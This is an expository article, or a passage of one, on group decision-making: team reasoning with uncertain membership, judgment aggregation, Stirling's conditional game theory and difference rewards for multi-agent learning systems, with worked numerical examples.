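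Even identical agents sometimes need to act differently. In a game that Istrate takes from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, 20 people can each send in their name, and a person wins a prize only if theirs is the only name sent. If everyone sends a name or nobody does, nobody wins. Without communication, their best common strategy is for each to send their name with probability 1/20, which gives each person about a 1.9% chance of the prize. If they can use a shared random draw to choose one sender, each has a 5% chance.

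### When a group's views differ from its members'

Kantian agents and team reasoners each work out what to do separately and reach the same answer. Many real groups have to decide when their members disagree, and they usually vote. Voting can leave a group with views that no rational individual could hold.

Suppose the footpath club will replace a footbridge only if the bridge is unsafe (p) and the club can afford a new one (q). Its three members vote on each claim and on whether both are true.

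| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | yes | yes | yes |
| Bob | yes | no | no |
| Cara | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member is consistent, but the club accepts p, accepts q and rejects "p and q". Bob and Cara both oppose a new bridge, but for contradictory reasons. Bob thinks the existing bridge is unsafe but too expensive to replace, while Cara thinks the club has the money but the existing bridge is fine. Mongin's objection to the Pareto condition involves the reverse case, a spurious agreement in which people with contradictory beliefs all want to go ahead.

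The club can restore consistency by voting on two of the claims and deducing the third, but the result depends on which two it chooses, so whoever sets the agenda can decide what the club believes. If it votes on p and q, it replaces the bridge. If it votes on p and the combination, it has to conclude that it can't afford a new bridge. If it votes on q and the combination, it has to conclude that the old bridge is safe.

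The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit concluded from such results that a group can be an agent with attitudes of its own. *Group Agency and Individualism* (Rovane 2014) summarises their position. List and Pettit recommend that groups take straw polls, make the logical connections between issues explicit and vote on premises before conclusions. A club that did so would decide to replace the bridge even though two of its three members oppose replacing it. Its decision would also depend on more than how many members accept "p and q". If Bob also thought the bridge was safe, the vote on the combination would still be one to two, but the club would now reject p and keep the old bridge.

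List and Pettit hold that facts about such a group don't reduce to facts about its members' psychology. But they also hold that the members remain natural persons and separate agents, and that groups should protect their members' rights and interests.

Carol Rovane, also a philosopher, thinks these two parts of the view don't fit together. She doubts that refined voting is enough to make a group rational, because people who vote the same way for different reasons will probably vote inconsistently on later questions. A rational agent considers everything it thinks and works out what would be best overall. Rovane believes groups can do this too, by pooling what their members know and reasoning from all of it together. Robert Oppenheimer asked for something similar on the Manhattan Project, when he told scientists to use joint meetings to work out what their combined findings meant, rather than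 arrive with conclusions to defend.

Rovane's main example is her philosophy department at Columbia, which had to decide on the requirements for its doctorate. She opposed every requirement except the dissertation. In its meetings, the department still had to consider how far foreign languages would help students, how much time they would take, and whether the reasons for requiring them were consistent with the reasons for requiring logic. Rovane argues that when she helped to work through these questions, her thoughts belonged to the department's point of view and not to her own. On her account, the thoughts that remained hers made up a smaller point of view than a whole human being's.

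She concludes that when a group becomes fully rational, its members typically stop being unified agents across their whole lives, though smaller agents can remain within those lives. She also claims that no agent, whether a person or a group, is a unit by nature, and that an agent's boundaries depend on which thoughts someone makes the effort to bring together.

List and Pettit could reply that a person can work out what her department should do without becoming part of another agent, just as a barrister can argue a case she doesn't believe in. Rovane chose to attend the meetings and set her own opinion aside, and she could have refused. If her own reasons explain that choice, her life looks less divided than she suggests.

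Her standard also excludes many groups that team reasoning treats as agents. She says that political theories like Rousseau's and Rawls's barely involve group agency, because each citizen can reach the same conclusion alone by the same reasoning. Two team reasoners in Hi-Lo do this too, so by her standard they would remain two individuals who think alike.

The dispute matters for a team's utility because accounts based on mutual advantage need members who still have interests of their own. Karpus and Radzvilas explicitly assume that switching to team reasoning leaves each player's personal payoffs unchanged. This assumption is plausible for strangers playing a single game, but in a department like Rovane's, members might agree on what would be best for the doctorate long before anyone could say how much each would gain from it.

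## What a member should do when others may not join in

Once a team has a utility function and a single best joint action, each member should do her part, provided that everyone else is reasoning the same way. But strangers who meet for a single game rarely have the common knowledge of group identification that the basic pattern of team reasoning requires. A player who thinks as a team member may meet someone who doesn't, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma she then can't bring about C-C by doing her part.

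### Planning for an unreliable team

The problem is fairly easy if the members know who will stay out. They can treat the outsiders' actions as fixed and look for the best combination of their own actions. Bacharach called this restricted team reasoning. If the column player in Hi-Lo is certain to pick Lo, a lone team reasoner should pick Lo too.

Usually nobody knows who else will join in. The more general version, circumspect team reasoning, therefore assumes that each player is a member with probability w, independently of the others, and otherwise takes a default action. A plan gives each player an action to take if she is a member. The team works out the expected value of U for each plan, allowing for every possible combination of members, and each member does her part of the best plan.

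This requires members to know w. Bacharach suggested that someone who comes to see a problem as one for "us" also gets a sense of how likely others are to see it that way. Gold and Sugden compare the members to those of an underground organisation who have all sworn the same oath. A member can't tell who else belongs, but she knows what anyone who belongs has sworn. In a footnote that Gold quotes, Bacharach says w must also account for people who identify with the group but then fail to reason as a team. If 90% of players identify with the group and 70% of those go on to team reason, w is 0.63.

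Pacuit and Roy (2010), in *Logic, Interaction and Collective Agency*, give a general definition of equilibrium for games in which the agents may be divided into teams in different ways. Each possible team, including teams of one, has a utility function over joint actions, and each way of dividing the agents has a probability. An equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each team, such that no team could raise its own expected utility by changing only its own plan. If every team has exactly one member, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

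### The thresholds in Hi-Lo

Suppose that anyone who is not a member plays Lo, and the members plan to play Hi. Both players are members with probability w², and they then get 2 each. Neither is a member with probability (1 − w)², and they then get 1 each. Otherwise they fail to match and get nothing. The plan is therefore worth

2w² + (1 − w)²

to each player. If the members plan to play Lo, everyone plays Lo and gets 1. The Hi plan is better when 3w² is greater than 2w, which means when w is above 2/3.

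An individual who expects the other player to pick Hi with probability w should pick Hi if w is above 1/3. Part of the gap between her threshold and the team's arises because they value Lo differently. The individual holds the other player's behaviour fixed, so Lo is worth only 1 − w to her, since she gets nothing if he picks Hi. A team that changes its plan to Lo changes it for both players, who then match for certain, so Lo is worth 1. Comparing 2w, the value of Hi, with 1 instead of 1 − w raises the threshold from 1/3 to 1/2.

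The rest of the gap comes from when the team makes its plan. Before anyone knows who belongs, the Hi plan can go wrong because either the row player or the column player may be the only member. A player who knows she is a member can rule out the case in which only the other player is. If w is 0.6, for example, the Hi plan is worth 0.88 in advance, so the team should settle on Lo. But a member who takes her own membership into account values the Hi plan at 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 and would want to switch to Hi. Bacharach's members have to keep to the plan made in advance, much as a group that multiplied utilities had to keep to its commitment about the red and blue hats.

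The same calculation works for other games with two players in matching positions. Let G be the pair's gain when both join in and L its loss when only one does, each compared with neither joining in. Joining is better if w²G is greater than 2w(1 − w)L, so w must be above 2L/(G + 2L). If L is zero or negative, joining is better for any positive w. The table applies this rule to games from earlier sections, with the average of the two payoffs as the team's utility.

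| Game | Default | Change if both join | Change if one joins | Join if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Lo | Lo | +1 | −1 | w > 2/3 |
| Aumann's Stag Hunt | hare | +2 | −3 | w > 3/4 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma (3, 2, 1, 0) | D | +1 | +0.5 | w > 0 |
| The same, lone cooperator gets −3 | D | +1 | −1 | w > 2/3 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma (10, 8, 6, 0) | D | +2 | −1 | w > 1/2 |

These figures apply when the two players' memberships are independent. If the players in Hi-Lo came from the same choir, perhaps either both would think as a team or neither would. Their choices would then always match, the Hi plan would be worth 2w + (1 − w) = 1 + w, and any positive w would be enough. Pacuit and Roy's definition allows memberships to be linked in this way.

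The default in Hi-Lo also needs explaining. A non-member who knew that w was above 2/3 and that members played Hi would play Hi herself, since her own threshold is only 1/3. The calculation therefore fits non-members who play Lo from habit, or who don't know that there are team reasoners. This isn't far-fetched on Bacharach's account, because only people who think in terms of "we" need to have a sense of w. If the non-members are well informed, everyone playing Lo is no longer an equilibrium when w is above 2/3, because the members would gain by switching to Hi together.

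In the Stag Hunt, the individual is more cautious than the team. Her threshold for going for the stag is 7/8, while the team's is 3/4. An individual who goes for a hare ignores the loss to a partner who has gone for the stag and comes home with nothing, but the team counts it. Between 3/4 and 7/8, team members should go for the stag, while well-informed individuals sensibly stick to hares.

### Cooperating with possible defectors

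If the team's utility in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma is the sum of the payoffs and the default is D, each cooperator adds 1 to the total whatever the other player does. When members cooperate, the expected number of cooperators is 2w. The expected total is therefore 2 + 2w if members cooperate and 2 if they defect, so cooperating is better for the team even if w is 0.01.

If the lone cooperator's payoff is −3 instead of 0, the total when only one player cooperates falls from 3 to 0, and the plan to cooperate is worth 4w² + 2(1 − w)². This is above 2 only if w is above 2/3.

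Gold and Sugden cite a review of experiments in which typically 40 to 50% of players cooperated, although they played once, anonymously and for money. If the cooperators are the players who saw the game as one for "us", as Bacharach thought, w is about 0.45. But the model would then predict that lowering the lone cooperator's payoff to −3 would end cooperation altogether, because the members would defect too. A gradual decline would need further explanation, such as members having different estimates of w.

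### Sugden's demand for assurance

In *The logic of team reasoning* (2003), Sugden describes a principle under which a person acts as a team member only if she has assurance that the others have endorsed it too. She needs reason to believe that each of them identifies with the group, accepts U as its objective, and will act on the same reasoning.

The last requirement looks circular. Gold and Sugden explain it by comparing it to a treaty that each country can ratify on its own, but that binds none of them until a certain number have ratified it. The principle also avoids using a member's own decision as a premise. The row player may have reason to believe that the column player will cooperate, and that he expects her to, but she can't assume that she will cooperate while she is still deciding whether to.

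Assurance can come from promises or from experience. If people in a town nearly always give directions to strangers who ask, each of them has reason to expect the others to keep doing so. A player who is sure that everyone else will do their part still has a decision to make because, as Gold points out, she may not endorse team reasoning herself.

Roth (2014), in *Team reasoning and shared intention*, doubts that evidence can supply the assurance. He argues that for team reasoning to be fundamentally different from individual reasoning, a team reasoner's belief that the others are team reasoners must be rational without resting on evidence. In Hi-Lo, good evidence that the other player will pick Hi would make team reasoning unnecessary, since Hi would already be the best response. The objection is weaker in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where evidence that the other player will cooperate gives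 a best responder no reason to cooperate but gives Sugden's team reasoner the assurance she needs.

### Who bears the risk

The two theories give different results in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma when w is low, say 0.1. Bacharach's member cooperates, because this raises the expected total from 2 to 2.2. Her own expected payoff is only 0.2, compared with 1 if everyone defected. Sugden's member has no assurance, so team reasoning doesn't prescribe an action, and if she falls back on choosing as an individual she defects. Gold concludes that Sugden's team reasoners don't maximise the team's expected utility when they are uncertain who will join in.

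Under Bacharach's plan, a member of this game expects 2w and a non-member expects 3w + (1 − w) = 1 + 2w. The non-member always expects 1 more than the member, and does better the more members there are. In the harsher version with −3, if w is exactly 2/3, a member expects 1/3 and a non-member expects 7/3. The average over all players is then 1, the same as if everyone had defected. Near this threshold, the plan mainly moves payoff from members to non-members.

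Bacharach could accept this. He thought that group identification might explain why people give their lives for nationalist movements. His member also isn't making a mistake by her own standards, because she identifies with the pair, so the 3 that goes to a defector counts towards what she wants. If U covered only the members' payoffs, cooperation in the standard game would give each member 2w and defection would give her 1, so she would do better by cooperating only if w were above 1/2. Gold and Sugden explain that Bacharach can't restrict U in this way because, in his theory, people identify with a group in response to the situation, and the team is whoever turns out to have done so, which means it doesn't yet exist when they identify.

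Sugden's condition protects members better, but how much depends on what counts as assurance. His framework is based on reasons to believe and sets no minimum probability. Suppose a member is 80% sure that the other player will join in. If that isn't enough, she stays out, even though planning to cooperate would give her 1.6 on average instead of 1. Her doubts may also keep the other player out, because he needs assurance about her. If 80% is enough, a defector will take advantage of her one time in five. The treaty analogy suits cases where people can check who has signed, and is less useful for two strangers who can't.

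### Team reasoners among individual reasoners

Whether team reasoners do well also depends on whom they meet and which games they play. In *Simulation of Group Agency*, Noichl and Marx (2023) report conflicting results from earlier models. In Amadae and Lempert's model, team reasoning died out among agents who played the Prisoner's Dilemma, while Newton found that it could survive in a slightly different setting.

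Noichl and Marx placed 100 simulated agents on a grid, where each played only its immediate neighbours. They varied the share of team reasoners and the mixture of games, which were Hi-Lo, the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma. The team reasoners followed Bacharach's model, with the average payoff as the team's utility. The rest were "classical" agents, who defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma and randomised in the other two games. No agent knew which neighbour it had just played, so none could punish a particular defector.

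The team reasoners had to learn w. Each one tried different values and tended to return to those that had brought it the highest payoffs, usually over the last 12 rounds. The value it settled on therefore brought high payoffs but might not match the true share of team reasoners around it. Learning from payoffs gave it some protection that Bacharach's members lack, because an agent whose neighbours kept exploiting it could lower its estimate and stop cooperating. In Noichl and Marx's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, team reasoners cooperated only when their estimate was above about 1/3.

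Team reasoners did better than classical agents when Hi-Lo and the Stag Hunt made up enough of the mixture, and worse as the share of Prisoner's Dilemmas grew. Team reasoners always earned more when there were more of them. Classical agents also tended to gain from their presence, except when all the games were Hi-Lo.

The classical agents were rather easy to beat, because they kept randomising in Hi-Lo even if every neighbour picked Hi. Noichl and Marx therefore ran the simulation again with individual reasoners who learned w in the same way and used it to choose what was best for themselves. These agents acted like team reasoners in Hi-Lo and the Stag Hunt but defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The team reasoners' advantage disappeared, which suggests that it had come more from learning about their neighbours than from thinking as a team.

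But as long as some of the games were Prisoner's Dilemmas, the average payoff of all agents still rose with the share of team reasoners. Noichl and Marx infer that whether team reasoning survives would depend on how selection works. If agents spread by earning more than those they play against, individual reasoners will probably take over. If an agent only has to earn more than some fixed amount, team reasoners may do better in some conditions, because average earnings are higher in a population with many of them, and so more of its agents exceed that amount.

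## Preferences conditional on other people's preferences

In all the theories so far, people know what they want before they start to play. A team reasoner may set her own payoffs aside in favour of the team's, but she doesn't revise them. Wynn Stirling's conditional game theory starts a step earlier, with people whose preferences depend on what other people prefer.

Hofmeyr and Ross (2019), in *Team Agency and Conditional Games*, give the example of a board of directors considering a hostile takeover. If the chair sends out the figures before the meeting, each director will probably arrive with a settled view. If she presents the same figures at the meeting, the directors can watch one another while they make up their minds, and the vote may go differently. An ordinary game can represent the settled views but not how the directors formed them.

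### From influence to a joint value

Stirling's *Conditional Game Theory* (2011) begins with a network in which an arrow from one agent to another means that the first agent's preferences affect the second's. An agent that nobody influences has a single utility function, as in an ordinary game. Every other agent has a conditional utility, which is a separate function for each hypothesis about what the agents influencing it most want, rather than what they do. Ordinary payoffs can describe someone who likes a walk only if her friend comes too, but not someone who starts to like walking because her friend likes it.

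Suppose a guide and a novice each choose between a high path (H) and a low path (L). The guide's utilities are 0.6 for H and 0.4 for L, whatever the novice thinks. The novice's utilities depend on what the guide favours. If the guide favours H, the novice is torn and gives H and L 0.5 each. If the guide favours L, the novice takes this as a warning and gives H 0.1 and L 0.9. Stirling requires each pair of utilities to add up to 1.

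He then combines them like probabilities in a Bayesian network, a diagram of how uncertain events depend on one another. The probability that it rains and the train is late is the probability of rain times the probability of a late train given rain. Similarly, the joint value of HL, where the guide takes the high path and the novice the low one, is her utility for H times his utility for L given that she favours H, or 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30.

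| | Novice: H | Novice: L | Guide's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide: H | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Guide: L | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Novice's utility | 0.34 | 0.66 | 1 |

Adding up each column, a step called summing out, gives the novice utilities of 0.34 for H and 0.66 for L, which no longer depend on a hypothesis. The row totals are the guide's original utilities, because nobody influences her.

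The example is simple because each person cares only about their own path. In the full theory, each agent can favour any joint action, so the guide would need four numbers and the novice sixteen, four for each joint action the guide might favour. The products then measure what Stirling calls concordance, which is how little conflict there would be if the guide wanted one joint action and the novice wanted another. Further summing out leaves a value for each combination of the agents' own actions. The full version quickly becomes unwieldy. In Stirling's example, three people buy a car, and one chooses the model, one the manufacturer and one the colour. Describing their preferences takes 584 numbers if everyone cares about everything, but only 20 if each ignores most of what the others decide.

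### When the group and its members disagree

LL has the highest joint value, at 0.36. But the guide's own best choice is H and the novice's is L, so together they choose HL, which has a joint value of 0.30.

To settle the conflict, Stirling uses each agent's maximin payoff, which he calls its security level. Summing out makes each person's utility depend only on their own path, so their security level is their highest utility, 0.6 for the guide and 0.66 for the novice. The group's level is the smallest individual level divided by the number of agents, 0.6/2 = 0.30. Stirling bases this on John Rawls's idea that a society can't be better off than its least advantaged member. A compromise must meet all three levels, and only HL does, so the guide and the novice take different paths.

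HL exactly meets the group's level of 0.30. If the novice gave H 0.51 and L 0.49 when the guide favours H, the value of HL would fall to 0.294, and no joint action would meet all three levels. Stirling suggests lowering either the group's level or the members' levels in small steps. If the group's level falls, the answer is still HL. If the group's level stays the same and both members lower theirs at the same rate, the guide is the first to accept her second choice, and both take the low path. The result depends on whose level is lowered, and Stirling has no rule for deciding that.

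The car buyers have the same problem. A green domestic convertible has the highest joint value, at 0.207, but the person choosing the manufacturer slightly prefers foreign to domestic, by 0.51 to 0.49, so Stirling's procedure selects a green foreign convertible, which has a joint value of 0.189. In both examples, the procedure starts from the members' favourite actions and uses the group's ranking only to break ties or block a combination that scores too low.

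### Why multiply?

Stirling and Felin (2013), in *Game Theory, Conditional Preferences, and Social Influence*, accept that beliefs and preferences differ, so applying the rules of probability to preferences needs its own justification. They adapt a theorem about degrees of belief that Richard Cox published in 1946. Their version has three conditions: influence never runs in a circle, raising one of the utilities being combined never lowers the result, and the result is the same whichever agent one starts from, which they call framing invariance.

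With three agents, one can combine the first two and then bring in the third, or combine the last two and then bring in the first. For these to agree, the combining function F must satisfy

F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z)).

Multiplication and addition both fit Cox's general solution, f(F(x, y)) = f(x)·f(y), where f can be any continuous increasing function. Setting f(x) = x gives multiplication, and f(x) = eˣ gives addition. For the guide and the novice, addition gives 1.1 for HH, 1.1 for HL, 0.5 for LH and 1.3 for LL. Starting from the novice could give the same four numbers, with suitable utilities for the guide and the novice. The requirement that the group's values also add up to 1 excludes addition, because these values add up to 4. Probabilities must add up to 1 because exactly one of the possibilities will turn out to be true. Stirling gives no comparable reason for preferences and treats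 the requirement as a harmless choice of scale.

Framing invariance is also more demanding for preferences. To get the table's values starting from the novice, we would need a guide who gives H 0.88 if the novice favours H and only 0.45 if the novice favours L. But the guide in the example doesn't care what the novice favours. With rain and trains, both directions describe the same set of days, whereas influence between people can go only one way. Stirling and Felin concede that the condition is strong, and that it would fail for a manager who refused under any circumstances to consider an employee's opinion. They require only that the reverse description exist in principle.

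Stirling and Tummolini, in *Conditional Game Theory as a Model for Coordinated Decision Making* (2018), argue from coherence. They call an agent subjugated if, whichever option it most prefers, the joint value is lower when it favours that option than when it favours any other, regardless of what the other agents favour. They compare this to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. A person can be led into one if their degrees of belief break the rules of probability. Stirling and Tummolini conclude that a group can rule out subjugation if and only if its preferences follow those rules.

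Multiplication prevents subjugation. Suppose the guide most prefers H, but HH has a lower joint value than LH and HL has a lower joint value than LL. Summing the joint values for each of her options would then make her own utility for H lower than for L, which is a contradiction. But adding the agents' utilities instead of multiplying them prevents subjugation here too, since it gives HH 1.1 and LH only 0.5. If nobody influences anyone, addition always prevents it, because the joint value rises with each agent's utility. A group can therefore avoid subjugation without following the rules of probability. The comparison with betting is also loose, since a Dutch book is a reason to have consistent beliefs because the believer would lose money, but the guide isn't betting on what she prefers.

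### What the scaling assumes

Utilities can be scaled to add up to 1 in many ways, and the choice can change the group's favourite outcome. Stirling says the scaling loses nothing, because it leaves each agent's preferences unchanged. But multiplying the guide's utilities by 4 and subtracting 1.5 turns 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.9 and 0.1, which also leaves her preferences unchanged. HH and HL then score 0.45 each and LL only 0.09, so the group's favourite changes from LL to a tie between HH and HL. The original numbers must therefore measure how strongly she prefers H on a scale with a meaningful zero, which the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem doesn't provide.

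Preferences also can't be divided the way probabilities can. Suppose the low path runs along both banks of a stream, and the novice doesn't mind which bank he walks on. If he splits his utility for L evenly between the banks, LL falls to 0.18 for each bank and the group's best becomes HH, at 0.30. It makes sense to halve the probability that he walks on a particular bank, but the low path is as attractive to him as before. If he instead gives each bank as much utility as L had and rescales, LL is worth 0.19 for each bank, which is still less than the 0.20 for every combination in which the guide takes the high path.

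Some comparisons are hidden in the scaling. A fixed total of 1 gives every agent the same amount of preference to distribute, though multiplication by itself, as in Nash's bargaining rule, doesn't require a common unit. The fixed total also stays the same for the novice whatever the guide favours, so he can't express that he would be happier overall if she favoured L.

Finding the group's security level then means explicitly comparing people, since taking the smaller of 0.6 and 0.66 treats them as amounts of the same thing. Dividing by the number of agents causes a further problem. Suppose four people who don't influence one another each give H 0.6. HHHH is then best for every member and has the highest joint value, but that value is only 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13, which is below the group's security level of 0.6/4 = 0.15. The choice everyone favours therefore fails the test until somebody lowers the level.

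### When influence is mutual

Stirling originally excluded circles of influence because they could lead to an infinite regress. If the guide's preferences depend on the novice's and the novice's depend on the guide's, neither can be determined first.

In *Modeling Norm-Governed Communities with Conditional Games* (2024), Ross, Stirling and Tummolini use an extension that Ross and Stirling published in 2021. It starts with any utilities for one agent, uses them to work out the other's, uses those to revise the first agent's, and so on. If all the conditional utilities are above zero, a theorem about Markov chains (processes whose next state depends only on the present one) guarantees that the utilities settle at the same values from any starting point.

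This makes the individual utilities definite, but it can leave the group without a joint value. Suppose a younger sister wants to dress like her older sister, who wants to look different from her. Each chooses between red and blue. The younger gives a utility of 0.8 to the colour the older favours and 0.2 to the other, and the older does the reverse. Both sisters' utilities settle at 0.5 for each colour. If we multiply the older sister's settled utilities by the younger's conditional ones, each way of matching scores 0.4 and each way of differing scores 0.1. If we start from the younger sister instead, the scores are reversed. Whether the pair does best by matching or by differing therefore depends on where we start, which framing invariance was meant to prevent. With 1 and 0 in place of 0.8 and 0.2, the sisters' preferences might never settle, because whenever one changed her mind, the other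 would change hers too.

Ross and colleagues put the settled individual utilities into an ordinary game and look for a Nash equilibrium or a similar solution. The players are then best responders again, with payoffs that other people have influenced.

### Individual preferences or group rationality

*Coordinated Rational Choice* (Tummolini and Stirling, 2018) argues that group coordination can rest on individuals' preferences alone. Stirling also claims that his theory provides a notion of group rationality alongside individual rationality. These claims are compatible if the group's ranking comes entirely from its members. Stirling's principle of endogeny requires this, since it forbids imposing a ranking on the group from outside. The theory is therefore individual-first about where the group's ranking comes from. It aggregates conditional utilities by multiplying them, whereas Harsanyi's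 method adds utilities. Only the last step is group-first, because it derives each member's final utility from the joint value.

Hofmeyr and Ross see the theory as a generalisation of Bacharach's. They accept that people sometimes act for a team, but doubt that people usually reason their way into doing so. For example, children as young as 14 months help adults with tasks without being offered a reward. A theory of influence can cover such behaviour without assuming deliberation, and they think it can also keep Nash equilibrium.

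But the joint value, unlike the U of team reasoning, measures concordance, which is how well the players' preferences fit together. This may have little to do with how good the result is for them. Hofmeyr and Ross give the example of a penalty shootout, where concordance is high when the striker and the goalkeeper want opposite things.

Hi-Lo and the Stag Hunt show how much this matters. Suppose the Hi-Lo players don't influence each other. Scaling their payoffs to sum to 1 gives Hi-Hi 2/3, Lo-Lo 1/3 and the mismatches 0. Summing over the other player's actions gives each player 2/3 for Hi and 1/3 for Lo. Multiplying these gives joint values of 4/9 for Hi-Hi, 2/9 for each mismatch and 1/9 for Lo-Lo. Hi-Hi ranks first, but the mismatches rank above Lo-Lo even though they give both players nothing. Summing this way has the same effect as treating the other player's actions as equally likely,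 which is the argument from ignorance that failed to justify Hi earlier.

In Aumann's Stag Hunt, the same method gives hare-hare the highest joint value, although both hunters are better off with stag-stag. Before scaling, going for the stag scores 9 + 0 = 9 and going for a hare scores 8 + 7 = 15. Stirling could reply that without influence his theory reduces to ordinary game theory, and the joint value adds nothing. But very weak influence would hardly change these scores. The group's ranking will favour stag-stag only if the hunters' conditional utilities already lean far enough towards it. Team reasoning derives that choice from what is best for the pair, while in conditional game theory it has to come from the network of influence.

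### Applications

Stirling and Felin apply the theory to the Ultimatum game. A proposer offers to split a sum of money, and if the responder rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but in experiments many people reject low ones.

Stirling and Felin allow only two offers. An index of "intemperance" sets the proposer's utilities, and an index of "indignation" sets the responder's conditional utilities. For some values of the two indices, the outcome with the highest joint value is also the combination of the players' own best choices, while for other values the two differ. Three of the four outcomes can have the highest joint value, so at least one of them is a rejected offer.

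A simple version shows how this can happen. Suppose the proposer assigns a weight of 0.6 to a greedy offer and 0.4 to a fair one, and the responder assigns rejection a weight of 0.7 if the proposer favours the greedy offer and 0 if he favours the fair one. Rejecting a greedy offer then scores 0.42, accepting a fair one 0.40 and accepting a greedy one 0.18. The score for rejecting a greedy offer is reasonable as a measure of fit, because greed and indignation go together. But Stirling and Felin call the outcome with the highest score the "maximum group welfare" solution, and here it leaves both players with nothing. They don't fit the indices to experimental data, so the example illustrates the method without testing it.

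More recent work focuses on "mindshaping", in which people influence one another's preferences instead of just guessing them. Ross and colleagues simulated groups of four players who could each contribute $0, $25 or $50 to a common fund, with a norm of $25. In one population, players had a fixed sensitivity to the norm. They followed it only if this sensitivity was high enough and the average contribution in the previous round had been exactly $25. A single player who ignored the norm could therefore end compliance for the rest of the game. In the other population, players influenced one another in occasional rounds, and their sensitivity could change depending on what they expected the others to favour.

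Over 100 games of 50 rounds, this influence raised the number of times players followed the norm from 126 to 4,653 when the model tripled the players' sensitivity for the $25 contribution and halved it for the other two. When the model tripled sensitivity for $25 but left the others unchanged, the number rose only from 105 to 147. The effect also disappeared as the multiplier for $25 fell towards 2.2. Ross and colleagues call the simulation a proof of concept. Its results depend on multipliers they chose, which build in the tendency to follow the norm when others are expected to. They also note that the theory is not useful for games with successive moves whose solutions depend on fixed preferences.

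*Mindshaping, conditional games, and the Harsanyi Doctrine* (Ross and Stirling 2025) uses the theory to model what happens before an ordinary game begins. It shows how mutual influence can help players find a correlated equilibrium, in which each player follows a signal and nobody gains by ignoring it. The handbook chapter *Mindshaping and strategic learning* (2025) presents the theory as a basis for laboratory experiments that could detect this influence and measure its effects.

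## Dividing a team objective into objectives for its members

Conditional game theory derives a ranking for the group from its members' preferences. Engineers who build teams of machines usually start instead with a team objective G, which gives every joint action a number as U does in team reasoning, and then decide what each machine should maximise. The machines have no earlier preferences to respect, so the only question is which individual objectives lead to a high G. The obvious choice, giving every machine G itself, often works poorly.

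### A shared goal and different information

*Elements for a Theory of Teams*, by the economist Jacob Marschak (1955), began the study of groups whose members all have the same goal. Radner (2018), who developed the theory with Marschak, defines a team as decision-makers who share interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may know different things.

For example, Ann decides whether to harvest a field, and Bob decides whether to hire a lorry. Harvesting with a lorry on a dry day is worth 10 to the farm. Hiring a lorry in any other case loses the farm 4, and a day without a lorry is worth 0. Ann can see the weather, but Bob is in town and knows only that 70% of days are dry. Their best plan is for Ann to harvest on dry days and for Bob to hire the lorry every day, which is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 4 = 5.8 on average. If Ann phoned Bob each morning, he could hire the lorry only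 on dry days, and the average would rise to 7. The call is worth making if it costs less than 1.2.

Two people who both want what is best for their farm don't need incentives. Team theory is a way to calculate who should know what and which rule each member should follow. But this calculation requires knowing the payoffs and probabilities, and machines that learn by trial and error have only the rewards they receive.

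### What a member's objective has to do

Suppose 100 robots each contribute to the team objective G, and each contribution varies independently by about 1 from round to round while the robots experiment. One robot finds a change that raises G by 2, but in the same round the other 99 together shift G up or down by about √99 ≈ 10. A robot that receives G as its reward can hardly tell whether its change helped.

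Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001), looked for rewards that avoid this problem. Their theory requires two properties of a reward. A reward is "factored" if, whatever the other agents do, a change in the agent's action raises the agent's reward exactly when it raises G. It has high "learnability" if it depends strongly on the agent's own action and only weakly on everyone else's.

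G itself is factored, but its learnability is low in a large team. A fixed reward for going to a particular place has high learnability, but it may send every robot to the same place. Tumer and Wolpert note in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* that a factored set of rewards can't, in general, be completely free of the other agents' influence. The aim is to remove as much of that influence as possible while keeping the rewards factored.

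### The difference reward

One solution is to pay each agent the difference that its action makes:

Dᵢ(a) = G(a) − G(a₋ᵢ).

G(a₋ᵢ) is the value of G when agent i's action is removed and the other agents' actions stay the same. Suppose two robots, A and B, each visit one of two sites. Site 1 is worth 3 and site 2 is worth 2, and a second visit to the same site adds nothing.

| A visits | B visits | G | A's difference reward | B's difference reward |
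|---|---|---|---|---|
| site 1 | site 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| site 2 | site 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| site 1 | site 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| site 2 | site 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

When both robots are at site 1, removing either one leaves G at 3, so each gets 0. If A moves to site 2, G rises from 3 to 5 and A's reward rises from 0 to 2. Both go up by 2, and this is no accident. If agent i switches from aᵢ to bᵢ while the others stay put, then

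Dᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − Dᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = G(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

because the term G(a₋ᵢ) is the same before and after the switch and cancels out.

The same cancellation works for any subtracted term that doesn't depend on the agent's own action. If "no action" makes no sense, the designer can compare the agent's action with a fixed default. Tumer and Wolpert call this the "wonderful life utility". Their "aristocrat utility" subtracts the average of G over the actions the agent might have taken. If B is at site 1 and A is equally likely to choose either site, this average is (3 + 5)/2 = 4. A then gets −1 for site 1 and +1 for site 2, which is again a difference of 2.

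Tumer and Wolpert tested these rewards on the problem of choosing, from a set of faulty measuring devices, the subset whose average error is closest to zero. Each device had a simple learning program that decided whether to include it. With 100 devices and 200 rounds, programs that received G did worse than a basic search that tried new subsets and kept any improvement. Programs that received the aristocrat utility did best, and with 1,000 devices they beat the search by a factor of up to twenty. The search had little time in 200 rounds, but all the learning programs had the same number, so the comparison between rewards is fair.

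### Potential games

A game is a potential game if a single function Φ of the joint action reflects every player's incentives to change its own action. In an exact potential game, whenever one player alone changes its action, its payoff and Φ change by the same amount. Difference rewards always produce an exact potential game in which Φ is the team objective G.

A joint action with the highest possible G is therefore a Nash equilibrium, since an agent could raise its own reward only by raising G further. In a finite game, agents who take turns improving their rewards will also eventually stop, because each improvement raises G and there are finitely many joint actions. When no agent can improve its reward, they are at an equilibrium.

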